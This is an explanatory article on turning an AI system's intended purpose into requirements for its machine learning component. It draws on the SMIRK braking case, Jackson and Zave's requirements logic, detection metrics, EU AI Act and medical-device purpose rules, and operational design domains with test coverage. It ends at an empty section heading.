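# Turning an AI system's intended purpose into requirements for its machine learning component

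## From what a system is for to what a model must do

Before engineers build a system, they usually write requirements, which state what it has to do. Finding, writing and checking these requirements is called requirements engineering. It gets harder when part of the system is a trained model, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Experts on driving or medicine describe the job in terms of roads or patients, but the people who train the model need to know what it should predict, which examples it should learn from, how much error is acceptable and how to test it. Somebody has to translate the experts' description into these terms, and mistakes in the translation are easy to overlook because a model can pass every test its developers set and still be wrong for the job.

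The requirements for a model start from the system's intended purpose, which is the use its maker states for it, including who uses it, on whom or what, and in which setting. A short example is "Help drivers on country roads by braking for pedestrians." That statement alone doesn't give developers enough detail to train a pedestrian detector.

### System, component, model and data

The sentence about country roads roughly describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its developers published it with its full safety documentation in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), and they stress that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. The system is everything that has to work for the car to stop, from radar and camera to brakes. The machine learning component is the trained model together with the code that feeds it and reads its output. SMIRK's component has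 two trained models, one that looks for pedestrians and one that flags images unlike the training data. The rest of the component is ordinary code, including a rule engine that checks, for example, that a detected pedestrian is not in mid-air. A detection by the pedestrian model must pass the other checks before the car brakes.

Requirements exist at four levels, and the table follows one strand of SMIRK's down through them.

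| Level | What it constrains | SMIRK's version |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The world, when the whole system operates | The car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Component requirement | What one component delivers, whatever technology is inside | The component recognises pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar puts a collision less than 4 seconds away |
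| Model requirement | A measurable property of the trained model | Estimated positions of pedestrians within 80 m are off by no more than 50 cm |
| Data requirement | The training and test data and their labels | Images cover distances from 10 m to 100 m; each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian and exceeds the tightest possible box by at most 10% in any dimension |

SMIRK's documents put the two middle levels under one heading. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), whose method SMIRK follows, separates them. Under AMLAS, the component requirement should not mention any machine learning technology or metric, so that it expresses what the system needs regardless of what engineers later install. Similarly worded requirements can also belong to different levels. AMLAS applies the 10% limit on boxes to the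 model's output, whereas SMIRK applies it to the labels. SMIRK also publishes a matrix that links model requirements to the data requirements that support them. Engineers call such recorded links, with their reasons, traceability.

Meeting a lower-level requirement does not always ensure that the one above it is met. SMIRK's component requirement covers all valid scenarios, but one of its model requirements allows the component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A model could meet that requirement and still violate the component requirement, unless something else, such as detecting the pedestrian in the next video frame, makes up for the misses.

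### What has to be true of the world

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two software researchers, worked out in the 1990s what it takes for a lower requirement to be good enough for a higher one. Zave dates the mature version to their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". A requirement R states what should be true in the world. A specification S describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world. A domain assumption D is a fact about the environment that the design relies on and does not itself bring about. The relation between them is

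D, S ⊨ R

which means that in every situation where D and S are both true, R is true as well. System requirements belong to R. Component and model requirements belong to S.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments, though payments may exceed entries for a while, as when a teacher pays for a whole class first. The controlling software can't enforce this requirement directly because it gets no signal when a visitor enters. It does get a signal for each coin and each push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The specification therefore relies on two facts about the turnstile, that each entry requires its own push beforehand and that nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these facts, it is enough for the software to keep the barrier locked unless coins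 outnumber pushes. Pushes then never exceed coins, and since entries never exceed pushes, entries never exceed coins.

Now suppose a child slips through behind a parent on a single push. The software registers one coin and one push and locks the barrier on time, but two people enter the zoo. S holds, but R fails because D, the claim that every entry needs its own push, is false.

*Gathering Requirements*, a textbook chapter on software with learned parts, gives a graver example. An airliner's thrust reversers must not deploy in the air. In 1993, the Airbus A320's software released them only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway compresses both. On 14 September that year, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, banked to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along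 the runway, but the reversers stayed locked until the left one touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died. The main cause was the crew's decision to continue a fast landing with too much tailwind, but the specification was also wrong for those nine seconds, and the software followed it. According to the chapter, developers spend most of their effort looking for code that departs from its specification, although false assumptions seem to be the more pressing problem.

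A milder case comes from December 2025, when a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. Sometimes, however, a car first requests a confirmation check. With so many signals dark at once, the requests piled up and the answers came late. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams, while Waymo wrote of delays "contributing to congestion". The design seems to have assumed that such requests would arrive a few at a time, which depends on the city's electricity supply as much as on driving.

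A learned component adds to D the assumption that the training examples resemble what the system will meet. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) paired a learned pedestrian detector with a hand-coded brake controller in a simulator and varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, with people crossing from left to right, or with bad weather. They treat a failure in extreme fog as a gap in the operational design domain, the explicit list of conditions the system is meant to handle, and the remedy is to state the limit. Any such list would have to include a small child at a crossing, so a failure there violates the requirement, and the model, its data or the controller has to change.

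### How a model learns and how people score it

Developers train most of the models in these examples by supervised learning. They collect inputs, such as camera images, and pair each with the answer they want, called a label. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs are close to the labels. Developers test the trained model on examples they kept out of training, since a model can do well on the images it was trained on and badly on new ones. SMIRK's developers generated 4,928 simulated scenes with people (eight figures, 616 scenes each) and 100 with cones, boxes and other shapes, and set part of the data aside for an independent final test.

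The usual scores come from counting right and wrong answers. Take an invented test of 1,000 images, 50 of which contain a pedestrian.

| | Model reports a pedestrian | Model reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present (50) | 45 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| No pedestrian (950) | 15 false positives | 935 true negatives |

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the model finds, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, 45 out of 60, or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Accuracy can mislead when what matters is rare. A model that never reported a pedestrian would have a recall of zero but an accuracy of 95% on this test. It would meet the example requirement in AMLAS, an accuracy of 0.93, if accuracy there has this ordinary meaning. Hawkins and colleagues themselves warn against relying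 on a single measure. They add that some errors are worse than others, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

A detector also has to locate what it finds, usually by drawing a box around it. Intersection over union measures how well the model's box matches the labelled one, by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Labelling errors can lower the score even when the model's box is correct. If a labeller draws a box 10% too wide and 10% too tall, which SMIRK's data requirement permits, a model that drew the tightest correct box would score 1/(1.1 × 1.1), or about 0.83.

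Detectors attach a confidence to each box, and developers choose a threshold below which the software discards boxes. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a label exceeds a set value, often 0.5. Mean average precision is the average over all object classes, and some benchmarks also average over several overlap values. It is useful for comparing detectors, but a deployed detector runs at one threshold, and a good mean average precision does not show how many pedestrians the detector misses at that threshold.

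Detectors pose a further difficulty because nobody can count the true negatives, which are all the places in an image where there is no pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* therefore limits false positives per image instead of the false positive rate. It also keeps a requirement of 93% accuracy, which nobody can test until accuracy is defined without true negatives.

### Why nobody writes the rule down

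In ordinary safety-related software, engineers break a requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code against them. In the University of York's *The importance of intent*, Rob Ashmore goes through the steps for thrust reversers, which should deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground. "On the ground" might first mean a signal from the weight switches on both main legs. A switch can break, so the engineers also accept one switch plus a wheel turning above some speed. But a crosswind can put the weight on one leg, and a wheel may slide instead of turning on a wet runway, so they have to refine the rule further. This work is slow, and the rule still turned out wrong at Warsaw, but anyone could read the rule and dispute it.

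There is no such rule for "pedestrian". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) cites evidence that rules only partly capture human categories of this kind, and that people also need examples. This conflicts with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which assumes that engineers have specified a component's safety requirements completely and can verify each refinement against them. More diligence would not supply the missing rule. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem et al., 2023) gives the impossibility of programming a function as one of two reasons for using machine learning, along with a model's ability to generalise to data it has not seen.

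So the training data stand in for the definition, which conflicts with the older scheme's idea of a specification. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) holds that a specification gives the implementer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. But developers training a pedestrian detector also need thousands of pictures of the environment. The specification S they can write down is a set of properties the model should have, such as a minimum recall in rain, and many different models would satisfy it.

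Some developers like this looseness because it means they don't have to argue over definitions. Hawkins and colleagues see a problem with rare events, where most accidents happen and examples are scarce. Ashmore advises developers to keep asking what a requirement is for, even when nobody will decompose it into code. Asking this about the thrust reversers identified crosswinds, wet runways and broken switches as cases to consider. A team training a model can make a similar list, then check how its training data represent each case and how its tests cover it.

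### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what it is specified to do. They accept that all complex systems have this gap to some extent. For systems that make decisions by themselves, they trace it to three causes, which they illustrate with automated driving and a hospital advice system.

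A driverless car's environment is complex and unpredictable. City streets contain people and vehicles of many different shapes and speeds. Conditions on the streets also change over time, partly because people will behave differently around driverless cars, so any list of situations the car may face will become incomplete.

The system itself is also complex, and its outputs can change in ways people do not expect. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a network might give 83% probability to a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26% to a pedestrian and 67% to a road sign in the next, though the two frames look the same to a human. Burton and colleagues point out that machine learning only moves the difficulty created by the missing specification. Developers no longer have to write the rule, but they have to show that the learned behaviour matches an intention nobody wrote down.

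The remaining cause is that decisions pass from people to the machine. It probably best explains why engineers could work with loose specifications for so long. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of somebody driving from York to London, who fills in the missing details on the way. The designer of a braking aid could likewise leave many details to the driver. Without a driver, somebody has to settle those details at design time, including when it is acceptable to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle.

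The hospital system, AI Clinician, advises on treating sepsis in intensive care. It uses 48 recorded variables to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors want to treat and cure the patient. The system pursues this aim by choosing actions that will probably move the patient to a higher-scoring state. It bases this choice only on the patient's present state, not their history.

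Engineers can narrow the gap by requiring less of the system. They can confine a car to mapped streets, add a second kind of sensor as a check, or keep a human in charge, but each option costs money or removes part of the system's purpose. A human in charge may also stop checking. AI Clinician's short list of inputs makes its task manageable, but some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, and the system could recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside would see that the patient already has too much.

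## Stating the intended purpose

The intended purpose is a sentence that engineers start from, and for many AI systems sold in the European Union it also has legal effect. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines it as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the setting and circumstances of that use. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

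Under this definition, the intended purpose depends on all the information the provider supplies, including advertising and sales statements as well as instructions and technical documentation. Suppose engineers train a system to read lung scans using data from adults in a screening programme, but the sales leaflet advertises it for every chest scan. The intended purpose then arguably covers children and accident victims, who are not in the training data. It would therefore help for engineers to review the leaflet before it is published.

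### What depends on the statement

The intended purpose helps decide whether a system counts as high-risk, the category with most of the Act's technical duties. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk under product law if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside body's approval, or is such a product itself, as some medical devices are. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. A program that ranks documents by relevance may therefore be subject to few duties in a library and many in a recruitment office, even if the trained model is the same.

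The provider of a high-risk system has to meet further requirements, and nearly all of them refer back to the purpose.

| Provision | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Identify the risks when people use the system as intended, evaluate the risks under foreseeable misuse too, and test against metrics and thresholds, chosen in advance, that suit the purpose |
| Article 10, data | Use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose, and that reflect the setting of use |
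| Article 13, instructions for use | State the purpose, the level of accuracy with its metrics, and known circumstances, including misuse, that may create risks |
| Article 15, accuracy | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and keep performance consistent over the system's life |
| Annex IV, technical documentation | Describe the purpose, give the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, and explain why the metrics suit the system |

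In Jackson and Zave's notation, the statement supplies much of the requirement R and some of the domain assumptions D. If the statement is wrong, a provider could satisfy every row of the table with consistent documents and still build the wrong system.

Article 3 also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The Commission's draft notes that such use is outside the intended purpose by definition. The provider therefore doesn't have to promise good accuracy under misuse, but must evaluate and address the risks. For example, a technician might upload an abdominal scan to software that reads lung scans. The provider can turn this misuse into a component requirement that the software refuse images that don't show a chest. A tired radiologist might also look only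 at the spots the software has marked. An image check wouldn't catch that, but the software could hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded a first reading.

### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change Articles 9, 13 and 15 or Annex IV, and its changes to Article 10 don't affect the table. Systems already on the market at those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

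The definitions have applied since February 2025, and one new ban that depends on them took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider that states a harmless purpose still breaks it if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

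The Omnibus also tied the definition of a safety component to the component's purpose. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger them, so a maker can't avoid the category by describing such a component as a convenience.

Articles 9 to 15 don't directly bind makers of cars and aircraft. The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into the laws for those sectors, and the Omnibus extended this approach to machinery. Medical devices remain under the Act, but the Commission may limit the Act's duties where device law already protects people equally well. It has until August 2027 to specify where.

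Providers also lack most of the detailed guidance they were supposed to have. The Commission's classification guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026, and the final version is due at the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Harmonised standards are further behind. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out that month. The trade site Ingenieros.es identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

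### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Medicine has worked with purpose statements for much longer. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does, by the label, the instructions and the sales material. It also includes what the manufacturer specifies in its clinical evaluation, the file of evidence that the device works in patients. A claim in the purpose statement therefore needs clinical evidence. *Intended Use for Software and AI Medical Devices*, a guide by the consultancy Hardian Health, notes that the device's technical file must also name the intended users.

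The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes a device's intended use from its indications for use. The intended use is the device's general purpose, which federal regulations define by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from their statements, the device's design or how they sell it. The indications for use are the disease or condition the device will diagnose or treat and the patients it is for. For example, marking nodules (small round spots in the lung) on chest scans would be an intended use, and "in adults who attend lung screening" would be part of the indications.

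The distinction matters because most devices that need FDA review reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the old one, but its indications may differ somewhat. Makers therefore have a reason to copy the stated purpose of an earlier product, whether or not it describes what their own hospitals need. Intended use also limits updates. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a maker can get advance approval for planned changes to an AI model, but the changes should keep the device within its intended use.

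Regulators from several countries try to agree on common terms in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) came from a working group that, according to the IMDRF's *SaMD Working Group Update* (2024), the FDA and Health Canada chaired together. It acknowledges that some countries separate function from disease and suggests describing both. The statement it recommends has seven elements:

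- the medical purpose
- the disease or condition
- the patients
- the users
- the setting
- contraindications, meaning cases where nobody should use the device
- the software's function, with its inputs, its outputs and their place in the workflow

Under this approach, two identical programs with different contexts of use count as different devices. The IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which covers AI-enabled devices, is not meant to replace this earlier work.

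### Splitting one sentence into fields

A product's stated purpose might be "helps radiologists find lung cancer earlier", which specifies a user, a disease and a benefit. The table splits this statement into seven fields. The entries are invented and show one of many possible interpretations.

| Field | A narrower statement | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Radiologists who report chest CT scans | Who takes part in tests of the product | How much experience and training they need |
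| Patients | Adults aged 50 to 80 in a screening programme | Whose scans the data must contain | How many from each subgroup, and whether accuracy must be equal across them |
| Input | One low-dose CT scan | The data format; no X-rays, no earlier scans | Which scanners, and what to do with a blurred image |
| Output | A mark on each nodule of 6 mm or more | The task is detection, and errors count per nodule | Who decides what is a nodule when experts disagree |
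| Decision informed | Whether to call the patient back for another scan | Which errors matter: missed nodules and needless scans | How many needless scans one found cancer is worth |
| Human role | The radiologist reads the scan first, then sees the marks | A person can still catch what the model misses | Whether radiologists will keep reading first |
| Claimed benefit | More early-stage cancers found than by radiologists alone | The outcome to measure and the comparison to make | What model accuracy would produce it |

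The word "earlier" alone could describe two different products. It could mean hours earlier, if the software moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue, or months earlier, if it points out a nodule that would otherwise be missed until the next annual scan. The first product needs one score for each scan, while the second needs locations within the scan. US regulations have separate device types for radiology software that sorts the queue, software that marks suspicious spots, and software that helps judge whether a lesion is cancer.

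The *AI4H requirement specifications* (2023), a set of checklists for health AI from a focus group of ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, list the health use (such as screening), the AI task (such as detection or classification) and the software's role in the workflow as separate requirements. This separation is useful because knowing that a system is for screening does not determine which AI task it should perform.

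The patients field affects how often the model's flags are right more than people may expect. For example, an invented model flags 90% of people with lung cancer and 5% of people without it. In a screening programme with 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer, it flags 90 of them and 495 people without cancer, so about 15% of its flags are right. Among 10,000 patients whose doctors already suspect cancer, 2,000 might have it. The model then flags 1,800 of them and 400 others, so about 82% of its flags are right. In practice the 90% and 5% rates would probably change too, since sicker patients' scans look different. If a maker tested the model on the second group and sold it for use on the first, customers would be disappointed to find far fewer of its flags were right than in the tests.

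The human role determines what happens after an error. The IMDRF document distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, from software whose output a user considers to software whose output takes effect with no user involved. At one of the degrees in between, the software filters out normal findings itself and sends only abnormal ones to a doctor. If the lung scan reader worked that way, no radiologist would see a scan that it wrongly passed as normal, so the limit on misses would have to be much stricter than for a second reader. The legal category would stay the same, because human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft.

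The claimed benefit is the hardest field to connect to a model. Suppose radiologists working alone find 80 of the 100 cancers in the screening programme, and the model also finds 80. If the model misses the same 20 cancers as the radiologists, it adds nothing. If it finds all 20 and the radiologists act on every mark, the programme finds all 100. The model's recall is 80% in both cases. Only a test of radiologists with and without the software can distinguish these cases, and even that test would not show that the cancers were at an early stage. The ITU checklist has an entry for constraints on "technical accuracy to clinical effectiveness mapping", but each developer has to work out the mapping.

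### Broad claims and drifting uses

Without fields like these, the original sentence names no comparison and no patients, so almost any test result would be consistent with it. The IMDRF document advises against excessively general or open-ended wording, as does the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software*, the MHRA asks for a clear and specific account of what the product does, whom it benefits, who should use it and where.

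In the EU, a vague statement of purpose may also bring extra duties. Under the Commission's draft, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently rule them out. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. This most affects models with no single purpose, such as the large language models discussed in a later section.

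Makers can also state the purpose too narrowly. Excluding patients with scarred lungs makes the product easier to build and test, but a hospital with many such patients will either get little from it or use it on those patients anyway.

Uses also change after release. Radiologists short of time may look at the software's marks first, or a hospital may run the software on scans taken for other reasons. If the maker's sales staff encourage such uses, the intended purpose has arguably changed, because their statements are part of its definition. If users do this unprompted, it is misuse, which the maker should have considered if it was foreseeable. The AI Act will also require professional users of high-risk systems to follow the instructions. In the UK, the MHRA expects manufacturers to review the statement of intended purpose regularly, and changing it triggers a new regulatory assessment.

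A customer can also take over the provider's duties. Under Article 25, a company that buys a general text-ranking tool and offers it for ranking job applicants becomes the provider, because it has turned a system that was not high-risk into one that is. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must then pass on its documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified beforehand that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Many original providers will presumably specify this, and the new provider will then have to write requirements for a model whose training data and weaknesses it may know little about.

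### Who decides what accuracy is appropriate

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, so the provider initially chooses one. This is reasonable, because no single percentage could suit both a lung scan reader and a CV sorter. Even for the lung scan reader, the right figure depends on the patients and on whether a radiologist reads every scan. A legal minimum would also encourage developers to optimise whichever measure the law named, even a misleading one such as accuracy, which was 95% for the pedestrian detector that never reported anybody. The provider knows the workflow, and when methods improve, it can raise its target more easily than a legislature can.

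But the provider bears much of the burden of a strict limit, in data, testing and delay, while patients bear much of the harm from a loose one. The choice between missed cancers and needless scans is also only partly technical, and a radiologist, a patient and a health insurer might each choose differently. An assessor can check whether a system meets the threshold its provider set, but may have little basis for calling that threshold too low. If two providers report different measures, a hospital can't compare their products.

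The Act partly addresses these objections by requiring providers to publish their accuracy figures and to justify their choice of metrics in the technical documentation. Harmonised standards could add common ways of measuring. The only standard available so far concerns how a provider organises its work, so the people drafting the others will have a large say in what "appropriate" means. Outsiders may find it hard to follow their work. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

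The argument for leaving the choice to the provider is convincing for the recall figure but much weaker for the trade-off behind it. A standard for lung software could let each provider choose its own recall figure and still require all providers to report the same measures, compare their products with radiologists working alone, and state how many needless scans they accepted for each additional cancer found. Hospitals could then see the trade-off, even if they disagreed with it.

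## Describing the conditions of use

A statement of intended purpose usually covers the setting in a few words, such as "for use on UK roads" or "in primary care clinics". A developer cannot tell from either phrase which images to collect. UK roads include both motorways and single-track Highland lanes. A clinic may have a darkroom and a trained photographer, or just a camera beside a window. Before anyone can train or test a model for the setting, someone has to replace the phrase with a list of attributes, such as road type or room lighting, and give each one a range of values. For automated vehicles, this list is called the operational design domain (ODD).

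### Roads

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, the standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which developers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Because each feature can have its own ODD, one car can have several, perhaps one for parking and another for motorways.

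The British specification BSI PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) provide headings for the list, with the same three at the top level. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Heading | What belongs under it | A possible entry for "UK roads" |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions, tunnels, roadworks | Motorways with a central barrier, no roadworks |
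| Environmental conditions | Weather, dust and smoke, light, connectivity | Rain up to 10 mm per hour, day and night |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle's own speed | Up to 70 mph, any density of traffic |

These entries exclude most of the UK's roads, so the maker would have to narrow the original phrase too. Some are also easier to enforce than others. Software can refuse to start away from a motorway, but it can't stop a pedestrian from walking onto one. An entry such as "no pedestrians" is therefore a domain assumption, and developers need to work out what the car does when it is false.

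According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the term "operational design domain" (ODD) is used for anything from the conditions people ideally expect to those engineers can actually specify. A sales team and a test team could therefore mean different things by the term without noticing.

### Clinics

The idea has spread beyond cars. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that the EU's aviation safety agency applies it to any AI-based system. Medicine mostly records the same information under other names, such as indications, contraindications and the inclusion criteria of a trial. For a model used to analyse medical images, the list of conditions needs to include at least the population, the site, the device and the image quality.

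One example is a model that screens photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes that can eventually cause blindness. The population might be adults with diabetes and no other retinal disease. The device needs its own entry because cameras vary widely. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* used images from Thailand's national screening programme, where clinics had at least seven camera models with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

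The site matters partly because of who works there. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on a comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were too poor to assess, against 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while a trained photographer took them in the specialty clinics. A developer who describes the site only as "primary care clinics" could miss this difference.

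Image quality can be made measurable. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, which tested a system in Chinese community health centres, a good image had to meet these conditions:

- 90% of the blood vessels are identifiable, apart from where signs of the disease hide them.
- The field of view is at least 50 degrees in both directions, with the centre of vision close to the middle of the image.
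- No shadow or reflection interferes with reading it.
- The exposure is neither too high nor too low.

Ophthalmologists there took the photographs in darkrooms. A clinic without a darkroom could apply the same definition, but more of its images would probably fail to meet it.

### From the system's conditions to the model's

Aircraft engineers allocate requirements from the whole system to its parts. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) does the same with operating conditions, giving each layer of the design its own operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which that layer should function properly. For a vision model, this means restating conditions in the world as properties of images.

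Suppose a car must recognise stop signs up to 80 metres away. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a sign 75 cm across is about 16 pixels wide at that distance. If the code shrinks each frame to 640 pixels wide before passing it to the model, the sign is only about 5 pixels wide. The system's condition of "up to 80 metres" then becomes "signs as small as 5 pixels" for the model, which may be impossible to meet.

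The developers then decide which attributes to keep. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that finds lane markings on a US highway. It keeps road surface quality because this affects detection, and suggests that ambient temperature may not matter. Excluded attributes stay in the ODD with a tag, so that a reviewer can see they were excluded deliberately.

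The reason for excluding a condition should also be recorded. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists extreme temperature among the things that degrade a car's camera. Including temperature and excluding it are both defensible, since heat may affect a sensor without changing how lane markings look. If the lane team records its reason as "temperature does not change the markings", a camera engineer can see that the team overlooked the effect of heat on the camera.

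The camera study keeps a factor if it changes the brightness or position of pixels and drops it if it only slows the frame rate or loses frames. That is reasonable for a model that processes one image at a time. Lost frames could still disrupt the software that tracks objects across images, so somebody has to assign that condition to another component.

The next step is to set a range for each condition. The camera study grades a lens scratch as "low" if the model can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection, so any model meets a requirement to work with "low" scratches by definition. Grading scratches by the share of the lens they cover would make the requirement testable.

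Finally, the developers divide the ODD into partial operational domains, each a subset that describes a particular situation. In the lane study, the first covers sunshine, and others are added by varying attributes that affect the model, such as replacing sun with rain. Each performance requirement lists the partial domains in which it must hold. The developers add partial domains until together they cover every condition relevant to the model, and return to earlier steps if a new one reveals an attribute they had missed.

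Merging partial domains into one tree can make the tree appear to include conditions that nobody has examined. Suppose a team has covered dry days, wet days and dry nights. The merged tree lists dry and wet under weather, and day and night under light, so it also appears to include wet nights. The team can avoid this by checking coverage against the original list of partial domains, not just the merged tree.

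### Counting the combinations

Even a short list of attributes produces many combinations. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists six features for a stop sign detector, with ranges to be set in discussion with domain experts.

| Feature | Levels | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
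| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage | none, minor, severe | 3 |

The six features give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and a seventh feature with four levels would make 6,912. Each combination needs enough test images to support a conclusion. The levels also leave gaps. For example, the table has no entry for a sign that is 80% obscured.

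Paterson and colleagues' robustness requirement for this table is that mean average precision stays at or above 0.90 over all the features and ranges. A team could read this as an average across all combinations. High rain and high fog occur together in 108 of the 1,728 combinations. A detector that scored 0.20 in those and 0.95 in the rest would average just over 0.90 and pass, though it would be nearly useless in the worst weather. The requirement should state that the minimum applies to each combination, or to each named group of them.

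Developers can reduce the work with situation coverage, which divides the operating conditions into a grid and counts how many cells the tests or requirements cover. The camera study builds separate grids for five types of factor, such as manufacturing differences and wear. These grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells, or 252 in total, whereas a single grid combining all the factors would have more than 80 million.

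Most of this reduction comes from giving each type of factor its own grid. Experts can also remove impossible combinations, but in the published numbers this shortens only one grid, from 144 cells to 108. The drawback of separate grids is that no cell combines factors of different types. For example, a scratched lens is in one grid and low light in another, so the method never covers a scratched lens at night. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work.

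Pairwise selection, a method from ordinary software testing, picks combinations so that every pair of levels occurs together at least once. The stop sign table needs at least 16 combinations, because rain and fog alone have 16 pairings, and about 20 are enough. But 20 combinations can include at most 400 of the 847 possible triples. A detector that works under any two of rain, darkness and a half-hidden sign might still fail when all three occur together, and the tests could easily miss that failure.

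It is hard to tell how many faults these reductions miss in practice. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) found that earlier researchers had produced manageable test sets without evaluating how well they found faults. A sensible precaution is to start with all the pairs and add the larger combinations that drivers or doctors already know to be dangerous.

### Pedestrians outside crossings

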